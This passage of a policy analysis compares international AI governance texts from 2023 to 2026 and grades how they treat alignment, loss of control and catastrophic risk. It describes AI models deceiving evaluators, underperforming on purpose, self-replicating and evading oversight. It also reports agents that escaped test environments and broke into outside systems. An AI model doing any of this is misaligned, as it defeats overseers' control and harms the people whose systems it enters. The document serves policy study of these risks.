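| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand since 2024 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The G7 code scores 3 on catastrophic risk because it says developers should consider weapons of mass destruction when they design tests. It scores only 1 on loss of control because it never mentions people being unable to stop a system. A lenient grader could raise this to 2 because the code mentions self-replication, which is worrying mainly because people might be unable to stop a system that copies itself.

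The Bletchley Declaration's two 3s are borderline. Both depend on the request that developers be open about their plans to prevent misuse and control problems. The governments only "encourage" this openness and want it to be "context-appropriate", so a strict grader could give two 2s instead. Value alignment gets a 2 because the governments mention it but request nothing specific about it.

### From declarations to EU law

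EU legislators were negotiating the AI Act when the G7 and the Bletchley governments published their texts. The Act became law in 2024, and its Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, includes wording from both texts.

The recital covers general-purpose models that could pose "systemic risks". It refers to what "international approaches have so far identified", then uses Bletchley's phrase about intentional misuse and unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent. All seven risks from the G7's code follow in the same order, including models that train other models and the chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The recital also reproduces a missing comma from the G7's reference to weapons "development, design acquisition, or use".

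EU legislators dropped the G7's note that offensive cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence. They also left out the word "catastrophic", although the recital mentions major accidents and serious consequences for public health and safety.

The EU had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and taken part in the G7 process, so when its legislators referred to "international approaches", they were partly citing the EU itself rather than a purely outside consensus. The agreement is still real, but the EU's wording shouldn't be counted as separate evidence of it.

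Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not themselves create duties; the Act's duties are in its articles. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines the relevant capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is similar to how the Bletchley Declaration defines the frontier. These rules applied from 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

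### Loss of control in the 2025 code of practice

The Act leaves the details of these duties to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote for the European Commission. The code's safety chapter cites recital 110 among its legal sources. The chapter's chairs included Bengio, who had signed the statement on extinction risk.

Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control loosely, without requiring it to be permanent, and lists ways it could happen. These include misalignment with human intent "or values", self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and AI autonomously creating or improving other AI.

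This list contains much of what the governments at Bletchley had left out. It includes "values" as well as "intent". Power-seeking resembles the clause about AI systems increasing their own influence, which was dropped from the Bletchley draft. The list also mentions AI improving AI, which was missing from the G7's clause on training other models, but it still doesn't describe a loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

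The procedure is also far more demanding than anything in the 2023 texts. A company should work out scenarios in which people might lose control of its model, test the model for them, and estimate the risk. The tests should guard against the model deceiving its evaluators, for example by performing badly on purpose. Qualified outside evaluators should normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find any.

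The company compares the results with risk levels it has defined in advance. According to CSET, the Georgetown research centre, if a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model until every identified risk is acceptable. This puts some limit on releasing dangerous models. The limit is weaker because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them to the EU's AI Office.

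The code also requires companies to estimate when their models will exceed the highest risk level reached by any of their existing models. A regulator can later check such an estimate against what happened, which would be impossible with a declaration that AI has "potential" for catastrophe.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The safety chapter has no practical effect on most signatories because their models are not advanced enough. The chairs expected its obligations to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's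 *Safety & Security Chapter*.

The code is a tool for complying with a law, so it isn't a typical principle statement. On the four-step scale, it would score 3 for loss of control and catastrophic risk, and at least 2 for value alignment and recursive self-improvement. It treats the last two mainly as possible causes of losing control.

Lawmakers elsewhere have also begun to refer to loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* lists California's Senate Bill 53 and a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal among the texts that mention it, although policymakers still do not share a definition.

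### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harms?

The new attention to catastrophe had critics from the start. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. It argued that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

Rashik Parmar, the head of BCS, the British professional body for computing, made the point more mildly after Bletchley. He told ITPro he was pleased that the declaration covered disinformation, which he considered more pressing than "speculation about existential risk".

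Bareis and colleagues developed the objection at length in a 2026 review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found bold claims with little support and frequent comparisons between AI and human minds. Few papers discussed the infrastructure that AI depends on or the power of the companies that own it. Bareis and colleagues argue that regulators who concentrate on the worst imaginable outcome neglect harms such as monopoly and the policing of vulnerable groups.

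Their review is good evidence that parts of this literature are poor. For example, a paper that dates the danger from when machines become conscious is of little use to a regulator. But the sample came from searching two academic databases for phrases like "existential risk" and "rogue AI". Much technical research on AI safety appears elsewhere or uses different words, so the review can't show that the case for concern is equally weak. Bareis and colleagues also count the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring existential risk into American policymaking, although he is one of the idea's best-known opponents.

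The philosopher Huw Price (2023) answers the *Nature* editorial directly in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals that failed in the cold. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

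For AI, Price suggests a much stricter standard. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he regards that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. By this standard, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would be 10,000 times too high. Dismissing the risk therefore requires extreme confidence that it is tiny, while taking it seriously requires showing only that it might not be.

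The figure doesn't mean much, because it is unclear what in AI corresponds to a flight. If every new model were allowed a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying humanity, and companies released a hundred models a year, the annual risk would be about 1 in 100,000. But Price's argument doesn't depend on the figure, since many researchers who worry about extinction put the probability far above any of these numbers.

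That is also Price's reply to a familiar objection, that his principle would let anyone block anything by imagining a terrible enough outcome. He accepts that this would be a problem if the probabilities were tiny. Critics like Bareis and colleagues would answer that the probability estimates are speculative. Price responds that doing nothing is also a decision, and that decisions about new risks always rely on experts' rough judgements.

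Price's argument refutes the claim that catastrophic risk deserves no attention. It is less helpful to a regulator with ten inspectors who must decide how many should check hiring software for discrimination and how many should test frontier models. Price acknowledges that money and time are limited, but thinks people should study both kinds of risk together because the same institutions will have to govern both. He also cites the argument that early decisions about a technology can restrict later ones.

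The texts of 2023 don't support the strongest version of the distraction objection. The G7's list of seven risks includes discrimination, privacy and disinformation. At Bletchley, the governments affirmed the urgency of "addressing" issues such as fairness, bias and privacy, but only the urgency of understanding frontier risks. The texts therefore give slightly more weight to present harms. The summit's agenda is better evidence for the critics, because ministers spent two days mainly on frontier AI when they could have discussed other issues.

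The drafting of the EU's code provides the best evidence of an actual trade-off. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, published in Tech Policy Press, criticized the drafters for downgrading a second category of risks from "additional" to "optional" while keeping a selected list mandatory. Under the final version, companies must still consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and loss of privacy. But a company may conclude that these are not systemic risks for its model, whereas it can't exclude loss of control from its assessment.

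Even here, concern about extinction was probably not the main cause. According to the same article, a participant in a workshop on the code said the drafters needed to reduce the requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Pressure to ask less of companies weakened the code's treatment of human rights, though other parts of the AI Act still cover discrimination in areas such as employment and credit. But the drafters had to choose which risks to keep mandatory, and they chose the catastrophic ones.

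## The summit declarations of Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, 2024–2026

AI summits followed Bletchley in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. In Seoul, ministers described the dangers of frontier AI more precisely than the governments at Bletchley had. The Paris and New Delhi declarations have many more endorsers but contain only general safety clauses. At a smaller meeting in Paris in November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration that names loss of control.

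### Three texts from Seoul

The Seoul summit produced three documents, which are easy to confuse.

| Text | Date | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, by leaders | 21 May 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, by companies | 21 May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI |
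| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | All the signatories of the leaders' declaration, plus Chile, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates |

The leaders' text is the mildest. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), ten national leaders and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". They supported the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. They also recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop frontier AI, a responsibility the Bletchley Declaration had called "particularly strong". They named no specific harm, so the declaration scores 1 on all four risks.

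According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises the British announcement, each company agreed to publish a safety framework, define thresholds for "intolerable" risks, and not develop or deploy a model that exceeds them. No government agreed to anything so close to a limit on development at any of the summits. However, the commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

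There was some reason to doubt that the companies would keep their word. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to allow testing of their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April Politico report that three of the four had not yet given Britain's safety institute the promised access.

### The ministers on evading human oversight

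The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two kinds of "severe risk". One is that a model could give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval.

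This is much more specific than Bletchley's "unintended issues of control", which could cover a disobedient chatbot that isn't evading anyone. A model's propensity is what it tends to do, which can differ from what it is capable of doing. For example, a model might be able to deceive its testers but never do so. By naming propensity as well as capability, the ministers accepted that some future model might tend to escape supervision without being told to.

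The Seoul statement also restores part of a clause that was cut from the Bletchley draft, about AI systems seeking influence at people's expense. It does not mention influence or power, but it does mention deception and unapproved copying, which are hard to describe as mere malfunctions.

The ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe". "Severe" is weaker, since a severe accident might kill only a few people, and the statement sets no threshold for deaths or damage. The change may matter little, because the ministers applied "severe" to specific abilities that developers can test for, whereas the Bletchley Declaration had applied "catastrophic" to frontier capabilities in general.

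The countries also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without suitable safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. A shared threshold would have been useful because a company that sets its own can set it high enough that its next model won't reach it.

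The statement scores 3 on loss of control and on catastrophic risk because of the planned thresholds. It narrowly scores 3 on value alignment because the ministers acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous models and wanted developers to build in safeguards such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight. A strict grader could give it a 2, because oversight is more a way of coping with a misaligned model than of aligning it. The statement scores 1 on recursive self-improvement because "adaptation" in this phrase usually means coping with new circumstances, such as finding another server when an operator shuts one down, and a model could do that without becoming more capable.

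Of the countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, although the EU, to which Ireland belongs, did. Mexico and New Zealand signed the statement without having endorsed the declaration, but New Zealand endorsed it five months later.

China's absence matters most, and the reason for it is unclear. The subject of control probably wasn't the reason, because China's own standards committee, TC260, warned four months later that AI might copy itself and try to seize control from humans. At Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined the companies' commitments on severe risks, but the Chinese government made no such commitment.

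### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. Its statement covers digital divides, open models, jobs, energy use, market concentration and international cooperation. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has one three-sentence paragraph on "Trust and Safety". In it, the signatories accepted that the benefits of AI depend on safety, commended the summits at Bletchley and Seoul, and promised to keep working on transparency and on the risks of AI to "information integrity", meaning mostly disinformation.

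The statement scores 1 on every risk. Disinformation is the only risk it names, and the words "catastrophic", "severe", "frontier", "misuse" and "control" do not appear. The word "align" does appear, but it refers to the signatories' own governance efforts. The signatories only "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, and they do not mention the thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss in France.

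Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* instead gives 61 countries, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories. The early list in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) added to the confusion because it included Estonia twice, left out Cambodia, and listed organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face and the consumer group BEUC alongside countries.

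Six countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration did not sign: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

The US government did not immediately explain its refusal, according to Reuters. The best clue to its reasons is Vice President J. D. Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned against regulation that could hold back AI and against what he regarded as ideological interference in how it works. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, later described the speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

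The statement said so little about safety, though, that the United States more likely refused to sign because of the rest of the text. The statement is about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI and refers to gender equality, the environment and international frameworks. A year later, Kratsios listed climate and equity as examples of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions".

Britain seems to have found the statement too vague rather than too intrusive. On the day, a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told reporters only that Britain would sign initiatives that were in its national interest. HCAMag reported the government's fuller explanation, that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

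The refusals to sign cannot have caused the thin safety paragraph. The same paragraph appears word for word in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that EU officials circulated on 7 February, three days before the summit opened. American diplomats may have objected to earlier drafts, but if they did, weakening the text did not persuade the United States to sign.

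### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit, the first in a developing country. The New Delhi declaration, in the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes, which the hosts called "chakras" or pillars:

- developing human capital, which mostly means training workers;
- broadening access to AI for social empowerment;
- the trustworthiness of AI systems;
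- their energy efficiency;
- the use of AI in science;
- "democratizing" AI resources such as computing infrastructure;
- economic growth and social good.

The passage closest to the four risks is under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". The endorsers noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest.

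"Potential security aspects" is a very vague phrase. An "aspect" need not be bad, a "potential" one need not exist, and "security" could refer to something as minor as a stolen password. At Bletchley, the governments had wanted to understand "risks" and had given examples. The words "risk", "harm", "safety" and "control" don't appear in the declaration, though some reports may give a different impression. Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’*, a machine-assisted translation from French, has "safe" where the official English has "secure".

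The declaration still gets a 1 on each risk because its endorsers called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, which is almost exactly the kind of general safety clause the grade is meant for.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration. Its main voluntary measure on security is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt. This could help a small country's regulator that can't afford to build its own tests, but nobody has to use the collection or act on test results. Other voluntary measures include a charter on spreading access to AI, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from other regions, a network of scientific institutions and guidance on retraining workers.

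AI companies also made new promises in New Delhi. One of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments is to help produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. In Seoul, a "frontier" commitment had meant promising to hold back a dangerous model.

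### How many countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration?

The official list has 92 names, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas. When India published the declaration on 21 February, the minister responsible counted 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which is why news reports gave both 86 and 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, and one more country joined later.

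The list includes the United States, Britain, China and Russia. No earlier summit text had been endorsed by all four. The list also includes Cuba, Iran and Myanmar.

The American endorsement came a day after Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected it was mostly cosmetic. He argued that focusing on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

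The speech and the signature are broadly consistent. The declaration creates no governance of the kind the speech rejected, and its endorsers promised to respect national sovereignty. It also omits "inclusive", "sustainable", "gender" and "human rights", the words that probably bothered U.S. officials in Paris. However, Kratsios warned countries against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic", and this declaration seems to be one.

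Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She told AFP, in a report carried by Free Malaysia Today, that the wide support, especially from the United States, showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and wouldn't meaningfully protect the public. Her inference is partly right, because the endorsements show that the text required nothing the US government objected to. But Cuba and Iran also signed, presumably for reasons other than pleasing American AI companies, so the support was probably wide because the text required so little.

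Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and longtime advocate of AI safety who had signed the Asilomar principles, was kinder. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought it mattered most that they existed at all. He wanted countries to build on them with binding law, so that AI development would not impose "unacceptable risks". That hope is reasonable for voluntary agreements in general, but the New Delhi text contains nothing on loss of control that a legislator could turn into law, and Seoul would be a better starting point.

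### The four summits compared

| Text | Countries | US | UK | China | Value alignment | Loss of control | Recursive self-improvement | Catastrophic or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28, plus the EU (29 since New Zealand joined) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 10, plus the EU | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | 27, plus the EU | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
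| Paris, 2025 | 58, plus the EU and African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90, plus the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Bletchley Declaration referred to alignment with "human intent". Seoul referred to "misalignment" without indicating what a model should be aligned with. Bletchley's "issues of control" became evading oversight in Seoul, and the later declarations mention neither alignment nor control. None of the five texts mentions recursive self-improvement, although the G7 had touched on it two days before Bletchley.

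The last two texts differ in a way the grades don't show. In Paris, the signatories at least commended the earlier summits for their work on safety, so a reader could follow the reference back to the warnings. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention the earlier summits by name.

### Wider membership or new policies?

One explanation for the change is that more countries joined, and most of them had other priorities. A government with no frontier AI company has little power over how companies build frontier models, but it can improve internet access, electricity and training. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* describes New Delhi as a summit about how countries can adapt AI to their own needs. The timing also fits, because the number of countries roughly doubled between Seoul's ministerial statement and Paris, when the warnings disappeared.

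But the Seoul statement fits this explanation poorly. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed it, so developing countries were evidently willing to endorse a warning about AI that deceives people. The original members were not outvoted by the new ones, either. Of the 28 countries that first endorsed Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris and 26 endorsed the New Delhi text, all except Nigeria and Türkiye. Any of them could have refused because the text was too weak, as Britain did in Paris.

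A larger membership might still matter because each extra government could object. It must be harder to find a sentence about loss of control that suits the United States, China, Russia and Iran than one that suits 27 governments, most of them on fairly good terms.

The other explanation is that the leading states changed their policies, as the United States clearly did. Under President Biden it signed the warnings at Bletchley and Seoul, and under President Trump its representatives attacked the focus on safety at the next two summits. The New Delhi text would therefore have been hard to strengthen without losing the American signature. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the US endorsement as noteworthy given the administration's general hostility to multilateral organisations.

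American policy explains the change of emphasis at Paris less well. France had dropped "safety" from the title by May 2024, half a year before Trump's election, when the leaders in Seoul were calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". France also had economic reasons for the change. President Macron announced plans for €109 billion of investment in AI around the time of the summit, and it is hard to attract investors to AI while warning that it might escape human control.

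The hosts probably mattered more than either explanation allows. A host government picks the themes and usually controls the first draft. Britain wanted a summit about frontier risks, France one about action and investment, and India one about access and development. The new members and the new American policy then gave nobody much reason to restore the warnings. People still discussed them in New Delhi, where António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, talked of making "human control" a "technical reality", but the declaration left them out.

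### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a much smaller meeting of about fifty participants. Nine governments signed the resulting declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. So did nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also contains the full text. The declaration cites, among other things, a September 2026 call for control of frontier AI.

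The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". None of the four summit declarations contains the phrase "loss of control". The signatories also want companies and governments to share information about "AI control incidents", and governments promised safe channels for employees who report systemic risks.

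Developers committed to build in ways of stopping any model operations "within their control", even while they are still training the model or using it only in-house. This is an improvement on promises that apply only after release, since a model could cause trouble before then. Limiting the commitment to operations within a developer's control is sensible, but it excludes the worst case, in which a model has copied itself onto someone else's computers.

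The declaration scores 3 on value alignment, loss of control and catastrophic risk, and 1 on recursive self-improvement. It refers to "large-scale damages" and "serious harm" but does not bring back the word "catastrophic".

This is useful evidence on why the earlier texts were so mild. France was the host both times, and Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway had endorsed the general wording in Paris and New Delhi. Either a smaller group let them write what they had wanted to write before, or they had become more worried since. Growing worry is at least part of the explanation. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) quotes Macron warning that the rapid progress of AI posed "real risks" to collective security, which was not his message in 2025. Britain's signature also fits its earlier complaint that the first Paris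 text was not concrete enough.

The US Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign the declaration. China did not sign either, and Google, Meta and xAI are not among the companies listed. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit at Geneva's Palexpo centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, back to back with a UN conference on useful applications of AI. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory until 2025, in charge of shaping the programme.

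The word "safe" has returned, but "safe use" suggests people handling AI properly rather than AI escaping their control. Swiss President Guy Parmelin was more ambitious in New Delhi, where he announced that the Geneva summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. That focus would be difficult to reconcile with the American government's rejection of global governance. The organisers have deliberately left room in the programme for new developments, and they plan preparatory events where governments, companies, researchers and civil society can propose topics. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

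## United Nations texts and the 2026 call for control of frontier AI

Ninety countries support the New Delhi declaration. The 193 members of the United Nations have adopted several texts on AI without a vote since 2024, but none goes beyond a general safety clause on any of the four risks. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for considerably more, including a possible UN institution for frontier AI. Campaigners wanted to go further still, and some called for limits on recursive self-improvement.

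### The UN texts of 2024 and 2025

The General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the text. The resolution promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and applies only to non-military systems.

UN members called for human oversight, and one of their examples was the review of automated decisions, which would help someone refused a loan by a program. In the strongest clause, they called for an end to the use of AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" or that pose undue risks to human rights. The Public Voice's termination duty of 2018 also required institutions to give up certain systems, but it applied when people lost control, whereas the UN clause covers any system that threatens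 rights, even one fully under its operators' control. An AI system that might kill everyone would be an undue risk to human rights, but nothing in the resolution suggests that anyone had such a system in mind. The resolution scores 1 on all four risks.

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. In the compact, they recognised that emerging technologies create "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and called for human oversight of technology. The pact opens with a warning about "rising catastrophic and existential risks". This warning is about the state of the world in general, and UN members did not connect it with AI, although the combined document contains both "existential" and "artificial intelligence". The compact also scores 1 throughout.

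The compact's main practical result was two new bodies, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others. The founding resolution lists many topics for the dialogue, including safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries. The resolution scores 1 on each risk.

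The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its meetings end with a co-chairs' summary, not a text that governments negotiate and adopt. Such a summary can record that people raised a subject, but it's poor evidence that governments agreed on it, so the Geneva outcome gets no grade.

The scientific panel is studying loss of human control, which the UN's member states have yet to mention in any of these texts. On 21 September 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the panel's brief on AI safety and "risks from loss of human control", according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). He also encouraged experts from frontier AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. Its members serve as individual scientists, and the General Assembly told them to avoid prescribing policy.

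### The call of 21 September 2026

On the day Guterres welcomed the panel's brief, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at UN headquarters in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is under 300 words, much shorter than any of the summit declarations.

The leaders justified the call by citing recent instances of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They named no companies, but The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes the likely cases. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models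 had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

This is a change from Bletchley and Seoul, where governments mostly described what AI might do. A minister might have found those warnings speculative, but could hardly say that about a break-in that the company responsible had announced. However, escaping a test is not yet loss of control in the sense used here, and the leaders did not claim that loss of control had happened.

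They also cited scientists and executives who feared that AI was developing faster than people could manage the risks. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that AI companies' concerns had prompted the initiative, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Earlier in September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the company, had put the chance above 10%. Days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all publicly called for slower development, which the government leaders did not do.

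The central sentence of the call is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Chinese texts since 2021 have contained similar phrases, but "control" is ambiguous in them because it could refer to a user switching off one system. It is less ambiguous in the call, where the sentence follows a description of AI systems getting round the people testing them. The leaders therefore probably had a more serious problem in mind than people placing too much trust in a system's output, such as a credit score.

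### Three demands

The first demand is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols. These should include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.

It is unclear what "mandatory" means here. The leaders addressed the demand to companies, which can require their own staff to carry out testing, but only a legislature can require it of companies. The signatories run governments and could have promised to propose laws. The demand might mean little more than the promises companies made in Seoul, or it might signal that legislation will follow.

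The term "pre-deployment" raises a bigger problem, because the incidents that alarmed the leaders happened before deployment. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so a rule that companies must test models before release would not have prevented the escape. Preventing it would require rules about how companies contain models while testing them or using them in-house. The commitment on stopping models during training, in the Paris declaration of November 2026, came closer to such rules.

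Under the second demand, governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. The clause on access may help explain why Kenya and South Africa signed. At the Paris and New Delhi summits, wider access to AI seemed to replace the warnings about frontier models, but this text includes both on one page.

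The third and most ambitious demand is that UN members build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

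The comparison with the IAEA is mainly useful for showing how much the call leaves open. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and put seals on it. An AI model's abilities are harder to measure, because the result depends on the test and a model might perform badly on purpose. The IAEA can also report a country to the UN Security Council, whereas the proposed institution would only bring states together to talk. The IAEA was founded more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and AI companies can release several generations of models in that time.

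The leaders did not specify any thresholds either. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), governments would have to negotiate them, along with everything else about the institution. Ministers in Seoul had already hoped to propose thresholds by early 2025. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the Paris declaration, signed seven weeks after the leaders' call, contains no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth.

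### Who signed the call

The Finnish president's list has 22 names. They represent the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland has two names because its president and prime minister both signed.

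This probably explains why press reports give different totals. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries and the European Commission. Counting Finland twice would produce that figure, but so would an additional country joining on the second day. The Straits Times has the right total but calls Singapore the only Asian country involved, overlooking Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

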